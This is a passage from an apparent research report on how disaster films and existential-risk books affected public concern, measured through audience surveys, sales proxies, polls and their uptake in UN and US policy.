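Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs Yale University's programme on climate change communication, saw the trailers for *The Day After Tomorrow* and realised that its release could serve as a natural experiment. In his grant application, summarised by Grantome, he predicted that the film would make people think of climate change as sudden and catastrophic instead of slow and gradual. His article *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) used two national US surveys, one a week before the release and one four weeks later. The second survey included extra people who had seen the film so that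 he could compare them with people who had not.

In his later account of *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports that 83 per cent of people who saw the film were concerned about global warming, against 72 per cent of those who didn't. More than 80 per cent of viewers expected more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. Viewers were also more worried, more willing to change their own behaviour and more supportive of climate policy, and they differed from non-viewers in how they meant to vote.

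The film probably had little effect on national opinion, judging by Leiserowitz's own figures, although he concludes that a film can change minds "at scale". About 10 per cent of Americans saw it. Even if it caused the entire 11-point gap in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it would have raised the share of concerned people nationwide by about one point.

A selection effect probably explains part of the gap between viewers and others, although Leiserowitz adjusted for age, politics and similar traits. The survey taken before the release cannot detect a change of one point, so it cannot show how large that part is. His best evidence is that viewers were more likely than others to think that warming could shut down the Atlantic current or bring on a new ice age. Few Americans would have believed this without the film or its publicity, so selection explains less of this difference.

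Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed people before and after a showing instead of comparing viewers with non-viewers. They visited a cinema in Norwich, in eastern England, five times in June 2004. Of the 404 people who began the survey, 301 completed both halves. Only 5 per cent said they had come because the film was about climate or the environment, while most had liked the trailer.

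Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a scale from one to five. About 26 per cent of viewers became more concerned, 61 per cent did not change their answer and 12 per cent became less concerned. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither. Lowe and colleagues suggest that people see environmental problems as connected, so being frightened by one makes them uneasy about the others.

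The viewers also became slightly less likely to think that they would experience climate change themselves. Their average answer fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from one ("absolutely impossible") to eight ("absolutely certain"). They could worry more about climate change and still expect it less, because the film showed terrible consequences through events that looked unbelievable. One person in a later discussion asked how anybody could freeze the world in a day.

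When the researchers asked what people would do, 44 per cent said they would do more than they already did, and fewer than 5 per cent saw no point in doing anything. This is evidence against Steyaert's prediction that a frightening film makes people give up. But people can easily promise to do more, and only 2.7 per cent said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government.

Lowe and colleagues invited willing viewers to discussions a month later, and 11 came. Several said that their concern had faded as daily life took over. One had started to recycle more. Another complained that the film, unlike a BBC programme, ended without telling viewers what to do.

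Reusswig and colleagues, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, questioned the largest group, in cinemas in six German cities, and matched the before and after answers of 1,118 people. The share who thought climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8 per cent before the film to 25.7 per cent after it, though the researchers had expected a rise.

Most of the viewers who became less sure about climate change did not become sceptics. Half of the viewers who had chosen "very probable" moved one step down to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9 to 11 per cent. The researchers think that viewers had expected slow warming in distant countries, and became less sure that climate change would happen when the film showed it as sudden cold in rich ones. Only about 10 per cent dismissed the film as pure fiction. Around 80 per cent thought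 that it exaggerated but had a basis in science, which may be why it unsettled them.

Reusswig and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group. This matters little for the change they measured on the night of the screening, but much more for their telephone interviews about four weeks later, when they could match only 101 people to their earlier answers. Those people were still a little more doubtful about climate change than before the film, though less so than right after it.

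The film did not make German viewers fatalistic. Asked for its main message, 82 per cent said that people should save the climate to avoid a disaster, and about 10 per cent said that nothing could be done. After the film, 71 per cent thought that climate protection was expensive but necessary, up from 62 per cent before it. This change may have been brief. In the small group reached by telephone, 41 of 97 people had said before the film that protecting the climate was not very expensive. The number fell to 29 straight after the film, but a month later it was 52 of 98.

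Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge surveyed one group of filmgoers before they saw *The Day After Tomorrow* and a different group afterwards. Their letter to *Science*, as reported in Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), found that people who had seen the film were willing to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases but were less likely to understand the science.

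This design avoids the weakness of the American comparison, because everyone had chosen to see the film. But the two groups may differ by chance, particularly if they are small. The answers to the question about money are also weak evidence of what people would do with their own money.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to contradict each other mainly because the researchers asked about different things.

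| What the researchers asked | Where | After or with the film |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you? | United States, Norwich | Higher |
| Is climate change real? | United States | More convinced |
| How probable is climate change? | Germany | Lower |
| Will you experience it yourself? | Norwich | Slightly lower |
| Do you understand the science? | Cambridge | Worse |
| Would you act or pay? | United States, Norwich, Cambridge | Higher |

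The first and third rows no longer contradict each other once concern is distinguished from perceived probability. A person may think a house fire unlikely and still worry about it a great deal after seeing one. In Norwich, the same viewers' concern and probability estimates moved in opposite directions during one evening.

The second and third rows conflict more directly. The Potsdam team did not define "climate change", so a viewer could take the question to mean the film's ice age. Before the film, 91 per cent of the German audience already called climate change very or rather probable, so that share could fall much further than it could rise. Fewer Americans were convinced, so a film that presented warming as an emergency may have taught them more. Selection may also explain part of the American result, since Leiserowitz mainly compared viewers with people who had not seen the film, whereas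 the Potsdam team compared the same people before and after.

Reusswig and colleagues say that the film made German viewers more willing to act, or to ask politicians to act. But Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, reviewed all five studies, including one from Japan, and counted the German one among those that found no rise in motivation for individual action. Both accounts could be right if the film mainly increased demand for government action. After seeing it, German viewers gave even more responsibility to governments and companies, and less to individual citizens. That fits the plot, in which the vice-president ignores a scientist's warning and private citizens can only flee.

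### *Don't Look Up* and immersion

In *Don't Look Up*, Adam McKay's 2021 satire, two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy life on Earth. The president worries about an election, television presenters want a cheerful story, and a technology billionaire persuades the government to call off a mission to deflect the comet because he wants to mine it. Everyone dies except a few rulers who escape in a spaceship. McKay meant the comet to represent climate change, so the film uses one of the least likely causes of extinction to criticise the response to a danger that is already here.

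Netflix reported 152 million hours of viewing for *Don't Look Up* in a single week, a record at the time. Dividing by the film's length gives about 66 million complete viewings, although some viewers will have switched off early. That is close to the total audience of *The Day After Tomorrow* after several months.

Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 people about *Don't Look Up* and examined the role of immersion in the story, which psychologists call "transportation". Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs about the world agreed with the story. They also marked fewer passages as false, perhaps because absorbed readers argue less with what they read.

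A lack of immersion would explain some of the responses in Norwich. A viewer who keeps thinking that the world can't freeze in a day is too busy judging the story to be absorbed in it. Satire may work differently. Robin Nabi and colleagues (2007) found that people argue less with a funny message, but also discount it as a joke.

A survey cannot easily show that becoming absorbed in a film changes what viewers believe. Someone who already fears climate change may become absorbed in *Don't Look Up* because it expresses a frustration she already feels, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may find it smug and lose interest. Absorbed viewers would then be more worried than bored ones even if the film had changed neither group's beliefs. To test whether absorption changes beliefs, researchers would have to vary how absorbed people become, for instance by interrupting the film for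 a random half of the audience.

### *Oppenheimer* and *A House of Dynamite*

Nuclear war returned to cinemas with Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* (2023), which earned more than $950 million worldwide. This biography of the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb ends with his vision of missiles setting the world on fire. Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) is closer to *The Day After*. A single missile of unknown origin flies towards Chicago, and the film shows the same few minutes three times, from the viewpoints of different officials. It ends without revealing whether the city is destroyed or whether the president retaliates.

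Researchers do not appear to have questioned the audiences of either film as they questioned audiences in 1983 and 2004. *Oppenheimer* would be difficult to study now because it is too late to record what its viewers thought beforehand. National polls are a poor substitute because Russia had been threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine for more than a year before the film opened, and it would be hard to separate the effects of the two.

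A character in Bigelow's film says America's missile defence has a 61 per cent chance of hitting the incoming missile, and compares it to a coin toss. The Missile Defense Agency objected in an internal memo that its interceptors had hit every target in tests for more than a decade. Earlier tests had failed more often, so the disagreement is partly about which tests to count and whether a planned test resembles an attack. The memo is evidence that officials worried about the film's influence, as defenders of deterrence had in 1983, but it is not evidence that the film influenced audiences.

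### How large, how lasting, and on whom

Most of the effects researchers have measured are small. The Norwich rise in concern is about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If answers follow a bell curve, the average viewer left the cinema more concerned than about 58 per cent of viewers had been on arrival, compared with 50 per cent if there had been no effect.

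A small effect on a large audience can still involve many people. In Norwich, the share of viewers who became more concerned was about 14 percentage points larger than the share who became less concerned. If audiences everywhere had responded the same way, the film would have left a net 10 to 14 million people more concerned. But audiences elsewhere may have responded differently, and many of those people would probably have lost their extra concern within weeks.

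Public interest faded quickly too. Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz measured visits to six websites about global warming. Traffic was higher than usual from ten days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* until 19 days after it. Some organisations put up special pages only on the day of the release, so they missed the first week of higher traffic.

The best test of how long such effects last comes from written fiction. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned nearly 2,000 Americans to read a short story about climate change or an unrelated story. The climate stories had small effects on several beliefs and attitudes immediately afterwards, but the researchers could no longer detect them a month later. Reading takes longer than watching a trailer and may involve more thought than watching a film, so a disaster film is unlikely to have much longer-lasting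 effects unless its images stay in people's minds longer.

*The Age of Stupid* (2009), part drama and part documentary, was meant to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists. Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man in a ruined world in 2055 who watches old footage and asks why people did not save themselves. Howell surveyed 241 viewers in Edinburgh before and after the film, then reached 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. Straight after the film, they felt more motivated and more confident that they could do something. By the follow-up, both feelings had returned to about their level before the film. Howell also found that the film had encouraged some viewers to cut their own emissions, so a short-lived feeling may occasionally lead to a lasting habit.

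Howell's study also shows why researchers should not simply ask viewers whether a film changed them. About 83 per cent said the film had increased their concern, and more than half said "a lot". Yet the share who called themselves "very concerned" rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. Part of the mismatch comes from the scale, because viewers who were already "very concerned" could not go higher. Howell also suspects that people who sympathised with the film overstated its effect on them.

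Her audience was not typical. Nearly 78 per cent had come partly because they cared about climate change, compared with 36 per cent of the German viewers and 5 per cent in Norwich who gave a similar reason for seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*. Almost 62 per cent had donated in the past year to a group that campaigned on the subject. Film-makers who stay close to the science and explain the politics tend to attract people who already agree with them. Emmerich reached many more people with no special interest in the climate, but he did so by showing a giant wave hitting Manhattan and an ice age arriving overnight, and many of them left believing that the danger was less likely than they had thought.

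## How many people did the books reach, and did public attention rise?

Nobody has questioned the readers of these books the way film researchers could question audiences in cinema foyers. Estimates of how many people the books reached usually start from the number of copies sold, which publishers seldom announce.

The only public sales total for *What We Owe the Future* comes from Scott Alexander, who wrote in the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Stone On EA* that the book had sold "only 100,000 copies in the whole world". He cited no source and did not say whether he was counting e-books, audiobooks or copies that charities bought to give away. He was arguing that effective altruism is small, so he had no reason to exaggerate. The figure is a fair guide only to the book's rough scale.

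If the sales figure is roughly right, most buyers were outside the movement's core, which Alexander put at about 10,000 active effective altruists. If each of them had bought two copies, they would account for a fifth of the sales. The grants that reimbursed student groups would have paid for less than 4 per cent of the copies.

There is no sales total for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but there is good evidence about its first two weeks. The forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reports that the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book list and eighth on the hardcover list. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) ranks the following week's 25 best-selling new nonfiction hardbacks, using till data from Circana BookScan. The book in 25th place sold 3,694 copies and Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not listed, so it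 probably sold fewer hardbacks than that in the US that week. The list leaves out e-books, audiobooks and sales abroad.

The same list helps estimate first-week sales. The book that had ranked ninth a week earlier had sold about 9,200 copies by then, which suggests how many sales it took to place near the bottom of the top ten. The *New York Times* compiles its list differently, so this is only a rough guide.

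MIRI (2025) gave no sales figure for the book in its December fundraising appeal. It said the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, but a book that sells well can still lose money if its campaign is expensive.

| Book | Best public sales figure | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Century* (2003) | None found | – |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | None found | – |
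| *The Precipice* (2020) | None found | – |
| *What We Owe the Future* (2022) | About 100,000 worldwide | Weak: a blogger's remark, with no source |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Probably under 3,694 American hardbacks in its second week | Good, but covers one week and one format |

100,000 copies is a large number for a book. The publishing commentator Jane Friedman cites a BookScan figure that 98 per cent of the books publishers released in 2020 sold fewer than 5,000 copies. The comparison slightly overstates MacAskill's relative success, because BookScan counts only American print sales and Alexander's figure is worldwide. His sales were still very small next to the television audience for *The Day After*, which at least 80 million Americans watched in one evening.

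### Ranks, ratings, searches and headlines

When sales figures are unavailable, people use substitutes such as bestseller rank, which only compares a book with others on sale that week. On the Publishers Weekly list, Kamala Harris's memoir ranked first with 170,124 copies sold, 46 times as many as the book ranked 25th. A book can also climb several places because its competitors sold poorly that week.

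Goodreads, a website where readers score books, seems more promising because a rating usually means that somebody read the book. *Superintelligence* had about 12,000 ratings around 2020. An effective altruist who plotted them over time found that they had accumulated at a steady rate, and took this as a sign that the book was still selling as well as ever. But Goodreads grew from about 20 million members in 2013 to about 90 million in 2019. If readers became more likely to use the site in the same proportion, a given number of ratings would have represented four and a half times as many readers in 2013 as in 2019. A steady rate of ratings would then mean that the number of new readers was falling quickly.

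Ratings can still give a rough estimate of sales. Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* sold about 45,000 copies in its first ten years and had about 4,000 ratings, or one for every 11 copies. The same ratio would give *Superintelligence* about 135,000 copies. But technology workers may be more likely than other readers to rate books online, and some people who bought the book because Elon Musk recommended it may never have opened it. If the true ratio is between five and 20 copies per rating, Bostrom's book had sold between 60,000 and 240,000 copies by that date.

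Searches measure interest in a subject, including among people who haven't read a book on it. Google Trends reports a term's share of all searches, scaled so that its busiest period scores 100. This shows when interest rose but not how many people were interested. Searches for "effective altruism" rose more in November 2022, when FTX collapsed, than in August, when MacAskill's book came out, so crediting the book with the whole year's rise would exaggerate its effect.

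Astral Codex Ten describes another mistake with search data. Lyman Stone, a critic of effective altruism, found that searches for the term clustered around San Francisco and Boston, where charitable giving was only a little above average, and concluded that the movement had hardly affected generosity. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that perhaps 2,500 of the ten million people in the Bay Area were effective altruists. If they gave 10 per cent of their income and everyone else gave 3, the local average would rise by about two thousandths of a percentage point, far too little to show on Stone's graph.

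Press mentions have the same weakness as searches, and a well-funded campaign also produces them directly. They measure how many articles were published, not how many people read them. MIRI says that mainstream reporting on the AI industry now routinely mentions the possibility of a rogue superintelligence, and that millions of people have watched interviews with the book's two authors. Both claims may be true, but AI companies and their critics also made news throughout 2025, so the book may not be the reason for the coverage.

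### Free copies

Charities close to effective altruism have given the books away for years. 80,000 Hours offers a free paperback to anyone who joins its newsletter. Subscribers can choose *The Precipice*, *What We Owe the Future*, *Doing Good Better* or the charity's own careers guide, and a partner called Impact Books ships it almost anywhere in the world for free. The charity tries to refuse orders that seem to come from websites listing free goods. It has suspended the offer when demand far exceeded its expectations, and it once left some orders unfilled.

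It is unclear whether people read these copies. Someone who gives an email address in exchange for a book has shown more interest than a student who picks one up at a freshers' fair, but has given up less than someone who paid $30. Even buying a book does not prove that someone read it, as Alexander's forgotten pre-order showed.

Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* offers the best test so far of whether giving a book away brings it more readers. The charity of the same name bought the rights for $30,000 and released a free digital edition in late 2019. In six months it gave away about as many copies as the publisher had sold in ten years. The book then gained Goodreads ratings faster than before, so some people read the free edition. But the new edition also had celebrity narrators and fresh publicity, and people who download a free file may never open it.

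Cheap copies can matter even if most readers take little from them. In 1945 *Reader's Digest* condensed Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, a defence of free markets, into 20 pages and sold a million copies at five cents each. One reader, Antony Fisher, later founded the Institute of Economic Affairs, which became one of Britain's most influential think tanks.

### How many people had heard of effective altruism?

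Rethink Priorities asked 6,130 American adults about effective altruism in a survey published in spring 2022, a few months before MacAskill's book came out. It estimated that 6.7 per cent had heard of the movement by a lenient standard, and 2.6 per cent by a stricter one that required some sign that people knew what it was.

The two standards are necessary because people often say they have heard of things they have not. Some misremember, some guess from the words, and some click "yes" to finish the survey. Researchers can correct for this by also asking about an invented organisation. Suppose 15 per cent claim to know effective altruism and 9 per cent claim to know the invented organisation. If people who have never heard of effective altruism also make false claims 9 per cent of the time, the true share is (15 − 9) ÷ (100 − 9), or 6.6 per cent. If the figures a year later were 17 and 11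 per cent, the corrected share would be 6.7 per cent. The raw figure would have risen by two points, although almost nobody new had heard of the movement.

Surveys after the collapse of FTX still found that most Americans did not know of effective altruism. A fair comparison with 2022 would need the same wording and checks, and even then could not distinguish readers of MacAskill's book from people who had read about Sam Bankman-Fried. Pollsters do not appear to have asked the public whether they had heard of "longtermism" both before and after August 2022.

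Even a perfect repeat of the survey would probably have missed the direct effect of MacAskill's book. With 6,130 respondents and true awareness of 2.6 per cent, chance can move the result by about 0.4 percentage points either way, or about a million American adults. If half of the book's 100,000 copies went to Americans, and each copy introduced one new person to the movement, awareness would rise by 0.02 points. A national survey could detect an effect only if publicity reached many times more people than the book did.

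### What people think could end humanity

Many people were already pessimistic about humanity's future before Ord or MacAskill wrote about existential risk. In the 2013 survey of four countries that Steven Pinker cited, 24 per cent of respondents thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that humans would be wiped out within a century. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues asked 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change, and 56 per cent agreed that "humanity is doomed".

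People tend to sound calmer when asked for a probability. In a survey of Americans by Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues, the median estimate of the risk of extinction this century was 5 per cent. Respondents typically said the risk would have to be about 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. This may be discouraging for Ord, since someone who accepted his estimate of one in six would still be well below that threshold. The researchers also found that arguments did little to change how highly people ranked the problem.

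The wording of a poll question can affect the results more than events in the news do. Three polls of Americans in spring 2023 gave very different impressions of how many people feared AI.

| Pollster | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, April | Name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years | 12% named AI |
| YouGov, April | Are you concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race? | 46% concerned |
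| Reuters/Ipsos, May | Could AI threaten the future of civilisation? | 61% agreed |

Few people think of AI unprompted, but many agree that it is worrying when a pollster suggests it. The Reuters/Ipsos question also covers disasters that would leave most people alive. Different questions produced figures of 61 and 12 per cent, so a campaigner and a sceptic could each truthfully quote the one that suits them. Only answers to the same question can show a change over time.

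YouGov asked Americans again in 2025, and the share concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37 per cent in March to 43 per cent in June, three months before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. Shortly after publication, the Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for that position and had no earlier answers to the same question, so its poll is not evidence that the book changed opinion.

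### Books or events?

Where pollsters repeated a question, the largest changes in public concern followed events in the news rather than the publication of the books.

In a Pew Research Center survey conducted during most of March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, 79 per cent of Americans called infectious disease a major threat to their country, more than any other danger listed. *The Precipice* probably contributed little to this concern, because it went on sale in the United States only in the last week of interviewing and Ord rated natural pandemics among the smaller risks.

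In an AP-NORC poll in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, nearly half of Americans said they were very concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons. MacAskill's book came out five months later. No earlier figure is directly comparable, but a book seems unlikely to have caused this concern.

Public concern about AI rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a repeated Pew survey question shows this most clearly. Pew asked whether people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release and four months after MacAskill's book. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023, and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. No bestseller on existential risk appeared during the rise. Pew's question covers jobs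 and privacy as well as extinction, but the Existential Risk Observatory asked a more specific one and found that the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 7 to 12 per cent between December 2022 and April 2023.

In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, the year after *Superintelligence* was published, 44 per cent of Americans worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023, 55 per cent did. Without a poll from before 2014, it is impossible to tell whether Bostrom's book had already raised the 2015 figure.

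The books may still have had an effect despite the timing. During the months when concern jumped, researchers who had worked on these risks for years published open letters about AI, and reporters interviewed them because ChatGPT had made the subject newsworthy. Some of those researchers and reporters had probably read *Superintelligence*. A book could therefore influence what the public hears in a crisis years later, which a poll taken at its launch would not show.

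### What a convincing test would need

A good test of a book's effect requires a comparison group of people who would have read it but, by chance, did not. Free-copy schemes could provide such a group cheaply. If 80,000 Hours received more orders than it could fill, it could remove the selection effect by choosing at random who gets a copy first, sending the others theirs a year later, and surveying both groups in the meantime.

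If 30 per cent of people without the book could explain what an existential risk is, and the book raised this to 35 per cent, the test would need about 1,400 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. If only half of those who received the book read it, the difference would shrink to 2.5 points and each group would need about 5,400 people. The charity's newsletter has over 500,000 subscribers, so a test of this size is possible.

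The researchers should settle their questions and publish them before sending out any books. They should ask about probabilities, priorities and knowledge separately, because a reader may learn a lot and end up less frightened. They should also question readers again after six months or more, since the effects of climate fiction had faded within a month.

Such an experiment would measure how the book affects people who order free books from a careers charity, but not the effects of the interviews, arguments and headlines that surround a launch. To measure those, a publisher could randomly choose which cities get billboards, local radio interviews and author events, and poll all the cities before and after. National podcasts and social media would reach every city, so this design would measure only the local part of a campaign.

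## Did the ideas reach governments and the United Nations?

Nobody can run a randomised experiment to test whether a book such as *The Precipice* changes government policy, so the evidence has to come from documents such as speeches, acknowledgements, draft laws and lobbyists' plans. An idea may get from a book into policy because an official reads the book, because its author advises officials in person, or because an organisation lobbies for the idea. In each case, the book's influence also depends on what the government would have done without it.

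### Boris Johnson at the General Assembly

On 22 September 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Toby Ord by name at the UN General Assembly, saying that humans are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". The official text, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (2021), shows that he also opened with Ord's comparison of humanity to a sixteen-year-old, using the same numbers. Reporters had the passage before Johnson spoke, and The National's *Boris Johnson to tell world to grow up on climate change* (2021) quoted it that day, so the line was scripted.

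Johnson used Ord's comparison to argue for action on climate change before the COP26 summit, which Britain was about to host in Glasgow. The news agency EFE reported, in La Prensa Latina's *COP26 must be ‘turning point for humanity,’ says Johnson*, that he talked exclusively about climate change. Ord ranks climate change fairly low among existential risks, at one-hundredth of the risk from AI. Johnson mentioned AI once, as a way to produce more food. He also praised humanity for releasing energy from the atom, although Ord dates the present period of danger from the first atomic bomb.

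Johnson also shortened the timescale. He wanted humanity to come of age at a conference 40 days later, while Ord expects it to need a long time to grow up. If a million years correspond to an eighty-year life, each year of that life represents 12,500 years.

Boris Johnson would almost certainly have given a climate speech without *The Precipice*, because he was hosting the COP26 summit. The policies he listed did not depend on the book either. For example, he reminded the Assembly that he had promised £11.6 billion in climate aid two years earlier, before the book came out. He had also already spoken about the dangers Ord considers greatest. In his September 2019 speech to the Assembly, he asked whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and wondered what synthetic biology might produce.

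The quotation doesn't prove that Johnson had read Ord's book. A speechwriter may have read it, or Ord, who had advised the Prime Minister's Office by June 2021, may have supplied the idea himself. Johnson got a memorable opening from the book and Ord got a very large audience, but there is no sign that the book changed British policy.

### Who advised on *Our Common Agenda*?

Twelve days before Johnson's speech, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a plan for the organisation's next 25 years. World leaders had asked him for it in September 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary. Within a week, two effective altruists, finm and ab (2021), described its main proposals in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*. Guterres wanted a Futures Lab to study the long-term effects of policies, a special envoy for future generations,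 and a declaration on governments' duties to them. He suggested that the Trusteeship Council, which had supervised territories on their way to independence and had been inactive since 1994, could act on behalf of future generations. He also proposed an Emergency Platform to bring governments and other organisations together in a major crisis, and a report on global risks every five years.

Guterres's staff consulted Ord as an outside expert. Ord stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should prepare for disasters worse than COVID-19, including existential ones. Both points appear in *Our Common Agenda*, which distinguishes today's young people from future generations and calls for institutions to be ready for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats". This is the best evidence that Ord influenced an official document,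 because his advice is known and the text matches it, but other advisers may have made the same points.

finm and ab also thought that a sentence about the nuclear age giving humanity the power to cause its own extinction evoked *The Precipice*. That is weaker evidence, since Jonathan Schell and many others had written the same thing decades earlier.

*Future Thinking and Future Generations* (Steven and Francuz, 2021), a background paper for the report, also lists Ord among eleven people thanked for their time and expertise. The others include Edith Brown Weiss, a legal scholar whose work had inspired Malta to propose a guardian for future generations at the UN, and Sophie Howe, then the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. David Steven of the UN Foundation and Bojan Francuz of New York University's Center on International Cooperation discussed the paper with the team writing *Our Common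 Agenda*. Volker Türk, who later became the UN's human rights chief, led that team.

The paper's main argument differs sharply from longtermism. Steven and Francuz concentrate on the 10.9 billion people whom the UN expects to be born this century, 85 per cent of them in Africa or Asia. William MacAskill's estimate of 80 trillion future people is more than 7,000 times larger. Steven and Francuz think that better education and access to contraception would mean billions fewer births and better lives for the people born. They call this "the paradox of future generations" and add that smaller is better. MacAskill is drawn to the total view, which would count the absence of happy people who were never born as a loss, to be weighed against the gain in quality of life.

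Guterres would probably have proposed an envoy without Ord's advice. His predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, had suggested a High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2013, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had adopted a declaration on responsibilities to future generations in 1997. The pandemic gave governments a reason to reconsider such ideas. Ord had more influence on the language about existential risk, because the UN's concern for future generations had mostly been about the environment. His book probably helped him get the invitation. It came out six months before world leaders asked for the report, and it made Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had first worked on poverty, a natural person to ask about catastrophe.

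UN staff did not always use Ord's terms as he would. For example, they called large-scale disinformation an existential risk, which finm and ab considered a misuse of the phrase. Disinformation might make a catastrophe harder to prevent, but it is hard to see how it could permanently destroy humanity's potential by itself.

Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) may also have influenced *Our Common Agenda*. It is about an international agency that defends future generations, mainly against climate change. In the Devex article *In short, longtermism has arrived*, Lynch (2022) quotes a UN insider who said that some contributors drew inspiration from the novel and called it the drafters' "talisman". Eleven days after publication, Devex added a denial from another UN official, who said the novel had no influence on the main authors, Türk or Guterres, and that any similarities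 were coincidental. Both sources were anonymous, so neither account can be checked. The official's account fits the older history of the proposals better, but the novel could still have made contributors more enthusiastic about ideas they already knew.

Officials wanted to distance themselves from effective altruism after FTX collapsed. They told Lynch that the 1945 UN Charter contained a pledge to save "succeeding generations" from war, long before anyone talked about longtermism.

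### What governments adopted

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) in Geneva saw *Our Common Agenda* as an unusual chance to influence the UN. In its July 2022 plan, SI (2022) identified 15 of the report's 69 proposals as relevant to its work. It wanted to stop officials from diluting the ideas of future generations and existential risk, and planned briefings, research papers, retreats and regular meetings with Guterres's office. One of its staff was a research fellow at the UN University, which gave him a formal way to contribute papers to an advisory board preparing for the Summit of the Future.

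The institute wanted the declaration to cover existential risk and to include people born after 2100. The plan is good evidence of access and intentions, but it was written too early to show whether the institute succeeded.

In January 2023, Ord published *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* with Thomas Hale, Finlay Moorhouse and Anne-Marie Slaughter (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023). They wanted the declaration to be short and to focus on a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development. They warned that negotiators would be under pressure to add a long list of other causes. They also wanted an envoy or commissioner to speak for future people, and a forum where governments could compare what worked.

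Governments had already asked Guterres to delay the summit from 2023 to 2024. According to Lynch, the United States and other important members of the Security Council had effectively blocked the Trusteeship Council proposal because they feared that reopening the UN Charter would invite other changes. Some poorer countries suspected that the focus on the future would distract from rich countries' failure to provide money for climate action and development.

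The General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September 2024, with the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex. Russia proposed an amendment against UN interference in countries' domestic affairs, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. In the Pact's opening paragraphs, governments say they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". Neither document is legally binding.

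| Proposal in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|
| Summit of the Future in 2023 | Held in September 2024 |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Adopted, but not binding |
| Special envoy for future generations | Governments noted the proposal but did not create the post |
| New role for the Trusteeship Council | Blocked by powerful states |
| Emergency Platform | Replaced by a request that the Secretary-General consider ways to improve the UN's response to global shocks |
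| Futures Lab | Established, with a planning horizon of five to ten years |
| Global risk report | First edition published in 2025 |

The Declaration concerns people who are not yet born, as Ord had wanted, although the Pact discusses them in the same chapter as young people. The Declaration is much less focused than Hale and colleagues had hoped, with commitments on peace, poverty, gender equality, racism, culture, the environment and education, among other subjects. Most of these are existing UN goals, so a government could keep many of its promises without doing anything new for future generations. The Assembly will review progress during the session that begins in September 2028.

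The most concrete new institutions came from the Pact's other annex, the Global Digital Compact. In August 2025 the Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments on how to regulate it. The Simon Institute had planned to argue for the safety of advanced AI in the Compact, but by 2025 ChatGPT had made AI a priority for governments everywhere, and they would probably have wanted such a forum even without the lobbying or Ord's book.

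Richard Gowan, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, doubted in 2022 that diplomats' thinking was really changing. He told Lynch that the long term was a fascinating subject for a diplomatic dinner party, but not something people worked on the next morning.

### The American law on catastrophic risk

In the United States, Congress passed a law whose name uses the language of books about existential risk. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) on 23 June 2022. The bill defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale". It listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies, and required experts to estimate the total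 risk over the next 30 years.

The request for an estimate resembles Ord's approach. His one-in-six risk for the century would be about 5 per cent over 30 years if spread evenly. But the senators defined existential risk as "the risk of human extinction", leaving out the permanent dystopias and unrecoverable collapses that Ord includes. Someone copying from *The Precipice* would probably have used its wider definition.

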